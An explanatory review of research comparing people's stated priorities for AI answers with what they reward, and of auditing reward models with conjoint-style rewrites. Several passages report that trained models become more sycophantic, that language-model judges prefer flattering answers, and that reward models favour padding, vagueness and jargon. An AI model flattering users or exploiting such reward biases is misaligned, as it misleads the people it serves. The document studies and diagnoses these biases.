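Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that older studies underestimated how well people know their own priorities. Those studies assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, but many people take shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. Accurate self-reports can look wrong if an analyst fits the wrong formula to people's choices.

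Morris and colleagues asked Americans to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, described by nine attributes. The participants then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices and found that only 40% of people had used the full weighted sum. The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

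About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a correlation near 1. Without them, the average correlations were 0.75 and 0.82, and the figure for films was 0.52. People were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and earned money for guessing their weights correctly, so they probably weren't just inferring their weights from their choices.

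A high correlation is evidence of self-insight, but it doesn't guarantee usable reward weights. In the earlier example, real weights of 60% for accuracy, 30% for completeness and 10% for tone became stated weights of 47%, 32% and 22%. The two sets correlate perfectly, but the stated weights make accuracy count about twice as much as tone instead of six times as much.

Cash and Oppenheimer used choice-based conjoint to test how well people know their own priorities. In their first study, people made 14 choices, each among three homes described on six attributes. They then reported the weights they had used, once as importance ratings from 1 to 9 and once as percentages adding up to 100. Cash and Oppenheimer kept the survey short partly because they suspect that making a hundred choices in a row pushes people to decide on one attribute. That may have happened to the home renters in Morris and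 colleagues' study.

In both designs, respondents saw every attribute labelled and reported on choices they had just made. A settings page that asks users what they want from an AI model makes self-insight much harder, because users describe their priorities in general terms and in advance, and later have to judge for themselves how factual or helpful an answer is.

### What people said and what they rewarded

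The PRISM data can be used to test whether people's ratings of AI answers match the priorities they stated in advance. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to show how strongly they agreed that an AI model should, for example, produce "factual and informative responses". In each conversation, up to four models then answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that the stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for preferring an answer, and suggests that the conversations, the models or the design of the task might be responsible.

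Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined the mismatch more closely in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. As is common with importance ratings, several attributes received similarly high scores. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100, factuality 89 and fluency 87, and 33 people gave all seven attributes the same rating. The researchers therefore measured each person's ratings relative to that person's own average.

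To find out what people rewarded, they had a computer measure 12 features of each answer. Seven were rough stand-ins for the surveyed attributes. For factuality, for instance, the computer counted numbers and capitalised words. The other five, including length, had no counterpart in the survey. The model of the ratings was

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k \beta_k x_{jk} + a_c + m_j + p_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of answer $j$, $x_{jk}$ is the answer's score on feature $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the revealed weight of that feature. The other terms account for the conversation ($a_c$), the model that wrote the answer ($m_j$), the answer's position on the screen ($p_j$) and random error ($e_{ij}$). Because $a_c$ captures whatever the answers in a conversation have in common, the weights come only from comparing answers to the same prompt.

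Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals got 5.56 more points, although length did not appear in the survey. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points and lists and headings added 1.93, while refusals and phrases like "as an AI" subtracted 2.14. Phrases urging caution made almost no difference (0.05), even though people rated the importance of safety at 80 on average.

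This doesn't mean that people want long answers in general. The PRISM researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words, and the median answer had 57, so a longer answer often had just a second useful sentence. Longer answers may also have been better in ways that the 12 features missed. The weight of length fell to 1.84 later in each conversation, when people compared two answers from the same model.

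### One attribute, three measures

Do people who say they care about factuality reward factual answers more than other people do? To answer this, the researchers let each weight depend on the person's stated priority:

$$\beta_{ik} = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik},$$

where $S_{ik}$ is how much importance person $i$ gives attribute $k$ relative to the other attributes. If $\gamma_k$ is zero, knowing someone's priorities reveals nothing about what they reward. If it is 1, a priority one standard deviation higher goes with one extra rating point for each standard deviation of the attribute.

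Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured the same seven attributes in three ways. The first measure was the single text feature they had chosen for each attribute. The second was a mix of all 12 features, weighted by how well each predicted whether people perceived an answer as factual, creative and so on. The third was the reputation of the AI model that wrote the answer, meaning how strong other participants had found that model on the attribute. The table gives $\gamma$ for each measure when all three are in the same statistical model.

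| Attribute | Text feature chosen for it | $\gamma$, text feature | $\gamma$, mix of features | $\gamma$, model's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the prompt | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Fluency | No cut-off or repeated text | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Safety | Phrases urging caution | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
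| Range of viewpoints | Phrases like "some people argue" | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Creativity | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Reflecting the user's values | Similarity to a self-description | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| **Average** | | **0.00** | **0.33** | **0.85** |

Stated priorities clearly match the ratings when the analysis uses reputations (0.85). An analyst with the same priorities and ratings but only the text features (0.00) would conclude that stated priorities are worthless. The difference between the two results is statistically solid, but the data can't show whether the result for the mix of features really falls between them.

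Most of the text features were poor measures of what people perceived. The count of numbers and capitalised words had an association of only 0.01 with how factual people found an answer, compared with 0.09 for length. A weak measure hides a real match almost completely. Suppose the true $\gamma$ is 0.85, and a text feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the quality people have in mind. The feature picks up only a tenth of the quality's effect, so the analyst should expect a $\gamma$ of 0.085. The standard error of the average was 0.09, so a match of that size would be indistinguishable from zero. (The measured associations may be somewhat too low, since people described only the answer they had liked best.)

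The reputation result is hard to interpret because the 21 models' reputations for different attributes had an average correlation of 0.92 with each other, so a model's reputation for factuality largely reflects its general reputation. The researchers tested for this by pairing each priority with the wrong attribute, such as factuality with creativity. The average match fell to −0.06, from 0.93 when reputation was the only measure included. A match of 0.29 remained after they removed the effect of each model's general quality, so people's priorities do contain some information about specific attributes. But reputations also average over many raters, which makes them more reliable than a measurement of one answer and could explain part of their advantage.

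Even the best match is modest. A priority one standard deviation higher is worth 0.85 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 5.56 points for one standard deviation of length for the average person. The comparison of three measures was also exploratory. The main planned test used the text features and found no significant match, but a planned secondary check using the models' reputations did find one.

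The scorers in a decomposed reward model can fail in the same way as the text features. If a developer multiplies the weight people give to factuality by the output of a scorer that counts numbers and names, the reward model will give higher scores to answers full of numbers and names, however good the survey is.

### Asking for shorter answers

Participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback after each conversation, which gave more information about length than the sliders did. The researchers used a set of rules to find explicit requests and found that, in at least one comment, 7% of participants asked for shorter answers and 24% asked for longer or more detailed ones.

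People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. The researchers estimated that someone who did so every time would have a length weight close to zero. The link also held when they used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing ratings they had just given. Once they added the requests to the model, the relative priorities from the sliders gave no detectable further information about length. These results are some evidence against applying Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism too broadly, because people could report on length when they had an actual answer to complain about.

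An independent coder agreed with about three-quarters of the requests the rules flagged, but the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests the coder found. Many people, for instance, ask for more examples without mentioning length. Still, the result suggests that asking about properties people can see ("Was this too long?") as well as about ideals would be an easy way to improve any preference survey.

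The reasons people gave for a particular choice were less useful for finding weights. Someone who said they chose an answer because it was factual usually rated it as factual too (a standardised association of 0.55), but the association between reasons and the measured text features was only about 0.03. A developer who wants to know whether length is driving the ratings therefore has to measure length rather than rely on the reasons people give.

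### Predicting the next choice

To test this match in practice, the researchers hid some of each person's conversations and tried to predict which of two answers the person had rated higher. A single set of weights for everybody got 65.8% of the pairs right. The researchers then added different kinds of personal information to personalise the predictions.

| What they added | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
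|---|---|
| Stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, applied to model reputations | 0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| The person's own fitted weights | −0.02 |
| The person's liking for particular models | 0.13 |
| Requests and comments from other conversations | 0.13 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | 1.11 |

The comments were the most useful personal information, but using them raised the number of correct predictions by only 13 per 10,000 pairs. The 95% interval was 2 to 24, without a correction for the dozen comparisons, so even that small gain isn't secure. The better pooled model raised the number by 111. It used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and can therefore represent curves and interactions that a weighted sum misses.

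However, people differed in how much weight they gave to length. On a standardised scale, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. These people were hard to identify because participants had a median of only six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02.

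The researchers' simulations suggest that so little data should produce this result. With realistic differences between people, the two estimates of a length weight would correlate at about 0.04. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with more data, then implies that each person would need around 65 conversations for the correlation to reach 0.5. A conjoint survey should need far fewer, because the researcher can make every pair informative about length. Estimates from short conjoint surveys still shrink towards the average person, but much less than these do.

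None of this tests conjoint analysis directly, because PRISM's sliders collected importance ratings without trade-offs or stated ranges. Priorities from a conjoint survey might better match how people rate answers, as conjoint weights have matched real behaviour in some other fields. The PRISM answers also come from 2023 models, which had crude length limits and made mistakes that current models rarely make. About 13% of the answers stopped mid-sentence.

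### The same people two years later

One possible excuse for the weak match is that people's wishes change. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 of the original participants, in 52 countries, about two years after the first study. The share who used AI models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Yet when participants saw the description of ideal AI behaviour that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. So the statements were stable, at least when people had the old text in front of them. (Nearly half of them edited it when given the chance, but the edits were mostly small.)

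Kirk and colleagues used the original ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One learned from everyone's ratings together. The other also learned a short code for each person, so it could answer each person differently. A third approach used the model without further training and added a description of the user to its instructions. For some participants, the description contained only demographics. For others, it also summarised their stated wishes and past ratings. Each participant then compared all three with the ordinary model, without knowing which was which.

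| Version of the model | How often people preferred its first answer | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and the user's own | 31.8% | About 355 characters |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | About 355 characters |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Description of the user in the instructions | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings. After full conversations, the model trained this way scored 4.33 points above the ordinary model on a 100-point scale, and the model tailored to the individual scored 5.78 points above it. Describing the user in the instructions made answers less popular than giving the model no information about the user.

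Length explains much of this ranking. The odds that people would prefer an answer were 1.57 times as high for each extra 100 characters. At that rate, the 49 extra characters in the trained models' answers would raise the odds by about 25% on their own, compared with actual increases of 31% for the pooled version and 46% for the personal one. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, most of the penalty for describing the user disappeared, but the personal version kept a significant advantage.

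Training also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, traits that few people would list as priorities. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait. But ratings rose most with how specific and concrete an answer was, by 4.88 points for each point on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy.

The study also tested how well GPT-4o could predict people's preferences from their statements. The model received each person's demographics, written wishes and self-description, read that person's four conversations, and tried to rank the models as the person had. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so the written profile left out much of what was predictable about their preferences. GPT-4o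 is now an old model, and a current one might predict better from the same profile.

### Readers and their taste in stories

Fiction seems like a better place to look for personal weights, since readers disagree about style far more than about whether an answer is correct. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers about their habits, their favourite genres and how important they found 12 qualities, such as original style, rich characters and a surprising plot. Each reader then compared 100 pairs of extracts, about 150 words per extract, and chose one from each pair. People who read the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance.

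A reward model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted the remaining 10 with 75.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a model of the majority's choices. Models that covered all the readers and included their survey answers were no more accurate than models trained on one reader's choices alone. Chung and colleagues concluded that stated preferences were of limited use.

Both comparisons probably overstate the accuracy of the personal models. During training, the researchers checked each model repeatedly against the test pairs and kept the version that did best on them. With only ten test pairs, luck has a large effect. The best of ten versions that guessed independently would score 74% on average. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, so the real inflation must be smaller, but it could still account for much of the gap between 75.8% and 67.7%. The models that used survey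 answers were tested on hundreds of pairs at a time, so luck could raise their scores less. *LiteraryTaste* therefore shows convincingly that readers differ, but not how much better their choices predict than their statements do.

Some of what readers reward may also be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces a data set of 317 million judgments across seven creative fields for studying such tacit preferences. A conjoint survey can't measure an attribute nobody has named, so its designer has to find candidate attributes in people's choices as well as in their statements.

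### Letting people correct the weights

Stated priorities may be more useful as corrections to weights that a computer has already inferred from choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that uses them this way. Its premise is that any two options differ in thousands of ways, so a few choices can't show which differences mattered. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we suspect the reason is Brown's small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet. An ordinary preference model doesn't include this kind of background knowledge, so the system gets it from a language model.

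The system first needs a list of attributes, which it produces in five steps:

1. It samples 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons to choose each option in each pair.
3. The language model groups these reasons into themes and condenses the themes into 10 or 15 attributes. Each one has a name and a description of its low and high ends, such as "Public" and "Private" for privacy.
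4. The language model compares pairs of options on each attribute, and a Bradley-Terry model turns its verdicts into scores.
5. A regression links those scores to the options' embeddings, the lists of 4,096 numbers that represent their texts. The result is a direction in the embedding space for each attribute, which the system can use to score new options.

After each choice, the system shows what it infers about the person's preferences on the three attributes where the two options differ most, using a sentence for each, such as "You aren't into action intensity." In one version of the interface, people keep or remove each sentence. In the other, they can change the level of preference, which for films ranges from "prefer to skip" to "love".

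The system averages these responses into a set of stated weights $\bar\theta$ and combines them with the choices. Write $u_t$ for the difference between the two options in choice $t$ on every attribute, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The final weights are those that minimise

$$-\sum_t \ln \sigma\big((2y_t - 1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

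where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term is the usual logit model, which pulls the weights towards values that explain the choices. The second discourages large weights, and the third pulls the weights towards what the person said. A larger $\mu$ means more trust in the statements. Before combining them, the system rescales $\bar\theta$ to the same overall size as the weights from choices alone, so what people say mainly affects the ratios between weights.

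Suppose someone faces ten pairs of AI answers that differ only in sourcing and ten that differ only in length. They choose the sourced answer eight times and the longer answer six times. Their choices alone give weights of 1.39 for sourcing and 0.41 for length, a ratio of 3.4. But in their edits they state that both matter equally, which gives weights of 1.02 each after rescaling. With $\mu = 2$ and the small second term left out, the combined weights are 1.19 and 0.69, a ratio of 1.7. With ten times as many choices in the same proportions, the ratio would be 3.0. The person's statements therefore affect the weights most when there are few choices, which is also when a developer most needs them.

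Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the system on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers repeatedly fitted the weights to all but one choice and predicted the one left out. For the group in each study that gave no feedback, they compared the named attributes with an equal number of random directions. For the other groups, they compared weights that used the feedback with weights from choices alone.

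| Study and group | People | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | Preference for the profile with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, no feedback | 153 | 8.1 | Not tested |
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | 146 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | 151 | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| Films, no feedback | 152 | 6.8 | Not tested |
| Films, keep or remove | 151 | −0.7 (not significant) | 1.07 |
| Films, change the level | 146 | 2.6 | 1.37 |

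The last column shows how people compared two written profiles of themselves on a six-point scale. Positive numbers mean a preference for the profile that used their feedback.

Good attributes helped more than feedback did, but random directions are a weak baseline. Compared with an equal number of principal components, the named attributes did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Their advantage over principal components is mostly that people can read and correct them.

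Feedback improved predictions in three of the four groups, but the gains depend on $\mu$, which controls how much the system relies on that feedback. The figures in the table use values of $\mu$ that the researchers tuned on some participants and tested on others. With the values they used during the experiments, the gains were 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 points for films, and only the 1.8-point gain was significant. A developer would therefore need a pilot study to set $\mu$ for each new topic.

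The default answers may limit how much the feedback adds. The system fills in each sentence from the choice the person has just made, so someone who keeps every sentence adds no information beyond that choice. People may also accept a suggested level they would not have picked on a blank scale. A survey designer could check for this by giving a random half of respondents a blank scale.

### People can endorse the wrong weights

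In the film study, people who could only keep or remove sentences clearly preferred the profile based on their feedback, although it predicted their choices no better than the profile made without feedback. Giving feedback on a profile may be enough to make people like it.

People's approval of a set of weights isn't evidence that the weights describe how they choose. WeBuildAI, a 2019 project with a food-donation charity in Pittsburgh, had people state rules for allocating donations and also trained a model on choices they made. They then decided whether the rules or the model represented them better. This is a reasonable way to settle who has authority over the weights, and people may have good reason to overrule their own choices, for example if those choices reveal a bias they would rather not have. A developer who wants weights that people endorse and that also describe their choices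 should ask for approval and test the weights on new choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues produced a list of 15 attributes for AI answers, but did not test their system's feedback on such answers. The list includes conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance, as well as sustainability and historical context, but not accuracy. It captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% for films, and its attributes overlapped more than the film attributes did. A language model can suggest attributes for a survey, but somebody has to check the list for obvious omissions.

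### A fairer test

Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment close to a conjoint survey. Researchers would vary the attributes of AI answers, check them independently, and ask people about the same attributes beforehand, in both abstract and concrete terms. For example, one respondent might rate the importance of brevity, and another might say whether they would rather read 50 words or 200. Both would then choose between answers of 50 and 200 words. Because everyone would be judging the same known difference, a poor match between stated priorities and choices could no longer be caused by a poor text feature.

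The same data would show how much the statements improve predictions. The researchers could fit one set of weights to the choices alone and another with the concrete statements as $\bar\theta$, then compare their predictions after five, ten and twenty choices. If the statements helped mainly in the first five choices, they could shorten a questionnaire for individual users. They would add little when a developer pools answers from thousands of people, because the choices would soon outweigh them.

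## Can a conjoint design audit an existing reward model?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment that would compare what people say they want with what they choose. If a reward model scores the same answers, the experiment can also audit the model by showing whether it trades one attribute against another at the rate people do.

### Two sets of weights from the same pairs

The audit has five steps:

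1. The researcher writes several versions of each answer, for example with and without sources, at 50 and at 200 words.
2. People choose between versions, and the logit formula turns their choices into part-worths.
3. The reward model scores the same versions.
4. A regression of the scores on the attributes gives the model's weights.
5. The researcher compares the ratios between weights on the two sides, along with their uncertainty.

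Ordinary linear regression is enough for the fourth step:

$$r_{pv} = a_p + w_S S_v + w_L L_v + e_{pv}.$$

Here $r_{pv}$ is the score of version $v$ of the answer to prompt $p$, and $S_v$ and $L_v$ are 1 if that version has sources and if it is long. The constant $a_p$ accounts for whatever the versions have in common, since scores on different prompts aren't comparable. Using the scores directly keeps the size of each preference, which would be lost if we turned them into picks in order to fit the same logit model to both sides. Picks could also make the estimates infinite. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so if it scored the sourced version higher in every pair, its part-worth for sources would be infinite.

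In the sourcing survey, people's part-worths were 0.99 for sources and 0.41 for 150 extra words. Suppose the regression gives the reward model weights of 1.98 and 0.82. Both weights are double the part-worths, so the model trades sources against length exactly as people do. The larger weights don't show that it overvalues both attributes, because the units of a reward model's score are arbitrary. Respondents may also have hurried and made more random errors, which shrink part-worths.

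Now suppose the model's weights are 0.6 for sources and 1.2 for the extra words. In the model's scores, 75 extra words would make up for missing sources, compared with about 370 for people, and a difference in noise could not produce that gap.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human responses, because scoring another ten thousand pairs with the reward model takes little compute. With a thousand pairs of each kind, the interval for the ratio of people's weight on sources to their weight on length runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. A model with a ratio of 0.5 clearly fails, while one with a ratio of 2 or 3 would pass. *DSArena* (2026), which compares human users with three language-model judges on 500 pairs of data analyses, has a good method for calculating the intervals. It resamples the pairs and keeps all the votes on each pair together, so that an unusual pair affects both the human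 and the model results. A conjoint audit should also resample whole respondents.

Ratios of weights become unstable if people barely care about the attribute in the denominator. It is safer to find the single multiplier that brings the model's weights closest to people's, then see which weights still differ.

Some developers use a prompted language model as the judge. Asking it what weights it uses probably wouldn't give a reliable answer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a logit model to language models' decisions in four simplified medical problems, where they could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. This gave an estimate of how heavily each language model weighed a missed disease relative to a false alarm. All the language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, struggled to describe the weights that best explained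 their own decisions.

### Rewriting twice

The first step is easy to get wrong, because a language model that rewrites an answer often changes more than the researcher asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then having GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. An auditor would have concluded that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

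Their remedy is to rewrite the answer again. GPT-4o changes the new version back so that it begins with a vowel, and the auditor compares the two rewritten versions, leaving out the original. Neither has typos, both score −5.6, and the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. For an answer $y$ that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

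where $\text{Re}(y,1)$ rewrites an answer to have the attribute and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ rewrites it to lack it.

Reber and colleagues prove that the accidental changes cancel out on average if the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions and those changes add to the score independently of the attribute. Length could easily break the first condition, because lengthening an answer may add a new claim, possibly a false one, while shortening an answer is more likely to remove claims.

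The choice of method also affects results for real reward models. Reber and colleagues found a much larger apparent effect of length when they compared the average scores of long and short answers than when they rewrote answers twice. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages.

### Padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

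*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a full audit so far, and it uses this method on both people and models. GPT-4o exaggerated one attribute of an answer, then reversed the change in a second rewrite. This produced 100 pairs for each of five attributes: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the study then tested four open reward models and three language-model judges on the same pairs.

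The human majority chose the padded answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For answers full of jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time. People and reward models both chose the more structured version in roughly nine pairs out of ten. Both split about evenly on sycophantic answers, but the language-model judges chose these answers 75% to 85% of the time.

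Bharadwaj and colleagues' main measure is miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. It averaged 39.4%, and for reward models it ranged from about 15% for structure to over 50% for vagueness and jargon. But miscalibration doesn't measure how far the weights differ, because it also depends on how lopsided the choices are. If people and a reward model each chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, and the pairs where they didn't were unrelated, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs. The low figure for structure is therefore mostly due to nearly everyone preferring structured answers. For jargon, unrelated choices would disagree on 49% of pairs, so the reward models, at over 50%, did no better than that. And when people split evenly, as they did on sycophancy, a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree with them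 half the time, whatever its weights.

The human verdicts were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 when the verdict on a pair was unanimous and two-thirds when it was two to one. Agreement averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, while three people flipping coins would average 75%. Participants could also call a tie, which lowers the score, so these figures don't prove that people chose at random. But the majority verdict on any single pair is a weak standard for judging a model.

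The overall rates are better evidence. Treating each majority verdict as one choice gives people rough part-worths of −0.68 for padding and −1.33 for jargon. The reward models' picks give 0.41 and −0.10. Noise can shrink a part-worth towards zero, but it can't systematically change its sign, so the difference on padding looks real. With 89 usable pairs, the 95% interval for the 33.7% rate at which people chose padding runs from about 24% to 44%. The result for jargon is less clear, because the reward models may be indifferent to it or other differences within the pairs may have masked its effect. The size of the score differences would help show which. *DynaCF* (2026) uses such differences, measuring how far a reward model's margin between two answers moves when a rewrite changes only the surface of one.

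Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical. They agreed with each other more than the paid participants did on any other attribute, but they were less independent because they knew what the study was testing.

Each pair in the study exaggerates a single attribute, so the data can't show whether people would accept some padding to avoid vagueness, or whether jargon is less annoying in a short answer. A conjoint design would vary several attributes at once. The researchers could still use the measurements to repair the reward models, which they retrained on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated attribute. The average gap between the models' rates and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0.

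An auditor also has to decide whether the extra words in a longer answer add information or only padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that reward models favour length more than people do, told GPT-4o to add length and "change *nothing* else". *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that language-model judges favour brevity more than people do, but it compared answers that models had written in the normal way, where a longer answer often contains more information. The two findings may not conflict, since people could easily dislike padding and still want more detail than the judges do.

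### Weights from data that already exist

Developers could estimate both sets of weights more cheaply from preference data they already have. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) estimated people's weights this way in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. For each of 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic data set, they had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

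No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, which was early evidence that human feedback encourages sycophancy. The researchers had originally separated agreement with stated views from agreement with implied ones, but they could not reliably estimate the two effects separately, so they reported the combined effect.

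Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated the weights of a reward model. GPT-4 Turbo labelled answers from the same Anthropic collection on 19 features, and the researchers regressed the reward model's scores on the labels, with a constant for each prompt. They did this for the model before and after it was trained on the collection. The weight of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the weight of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two versions' scores covered similar ranges (about 14 and 15 points), so a change of scale probably doesn't explain the fall in eloquence's weight, and it can't explain the change of sign in harmlessness's.

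These two regressions resemble the two halves of an audit, but their weights can't be compared directly because the lists of features differ and the features are labelled in different ways.

Both studies also needed a list of features in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derive the features from the data. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of paired answers. This network describes each difference using a few of 32 features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and names that feature. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. On average across seven data sets, the features captured 67% of a reward model's advantage over guessing.

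This approach finds attributes that a survey designer might never have listed. On LMArena, a site where people vote on AI answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the other answer was unsafe. The features also show which attributes vary enough in a data set for their weights to be estimated.

However, Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not be what caused people's choices. In one data set, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. The examples suggest that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. If a topic nearly always appears where it is irrelevant, a regression can't tell whether annotators disliked the topic or the irrelevance.

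Jargon is another example. In a sample of the reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the answer with jargon 20.9% of the time. The gap may be partly because different people judged the two sets, or because GPT-4o's jargon was unusually heavy. But jargon in natural answers probably also comes with expertise, and a regression would attribute some of the effect of expertise to jargon.

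Revel and colleagues dropped features that the others predicted too well (with an $R^2$ above 0.8). This makes the remaining weights more stable, but those weights then absorb the influence of the dropped features. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. A better approach is to use existing data to find candidate attributes, then vary them deliberately. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests reward models this way by adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, removing it from the higher-scoring one, and checking whether both scores move as expected.

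### Attributes missing from the list

Leaving an attribute out of the audit does different damage depending on the pairs. Suppose an auditor of natural pairs has no measure of accuracy, and sourced answers score $d$ points higher on accuracy than unsourced ones. The estimated weight of sources is then about

$$w_S + w_A\, d,$$

where $w_S$ and $w_A$ are the true weights of sources and accuracy. If people and the reward model value accuracy differently, the audit will report a mismatch on sources even when they agree about sources perfectly. In well-made rewritten pairs, $d$ is zero and the weight of sources is correct, but the audit says nothing about accuracy.

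Even a long list of attributes may be incomplete. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares language-model judges on an inventory of 87 attributes and finds that judges can agree on the attributes of two answers and still pick different winners. They may weigh the attributes differently, or may be responding to something outside the inventory. An auditor can check for missing attributes by using the listed ones to predict people's choices and the reward model's scores on new pairs. If the predictions are much less accurate for the scores than for the choices, the reward model is probably rewarding something that isn't on the list.

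### Weights on paper and in practice

An audit can be useful even when the developer of a decomposed reward model can look up its weights, because those nominal weights don't show how much each scorer contributes to a verdict. In the boiling-water example, accuracy had the largest weight but contributed nothing because the two answers tied on it.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, studied this in mixture-of-experts reward models. These contain several scorers, called experts, and a router that sets their weights for each prompt, much like ArmoRM's gating network. Expert $k$'s contribution to preferring answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

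$$c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big],$$

where $\pi_k(x)$ is the expert's weight for prompt $x$ and $r_k$ is its score.

The researchers trained a model with 20 experts on Reddit data. In the pairs where an expert had its highest weight, it preferred the same answer as the whole model 77.9% of the time, compared with 93.4% in pairs selected by the size of its contribution. In a model trained to make the weights themselves easier to interpret, agreement on the high-weight pairs was only 57.6%, not much better than chance. Some of the higher agreement for contributions is automatic, because a large contribution moves the total toward the answer that the expert prefers. And when the researchers removed the expert from the first model, the model's preferred answer changed in only about 8% of pairs under either method of selection. The study is therefore stronger evidence against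 interpreting weights on their own than for any particular alternative.

A change in the text can also affect several scorers at once. If adding an attribute changes each scorer's output by $\Delta s_i$, its total effect on the reward is

$$\sum_i w_i\, \Delta s_i.$$

Suppose the sourcing scorer has a weight of 0.2 and the accuracy scorer a weight of 0.5. Adding citations raises the sourcing score by 1. It also raises the accuracy score by 0.4, although the facts are the same, because the accuracy scorer treats citations as a sign of accuracy. The citations are worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, twice the nominal sourcing weight. A developer could copy weights perfectly from a conjoint survey and still have a reward model that overvalues sources, which only an audit of the finished model would reveal.

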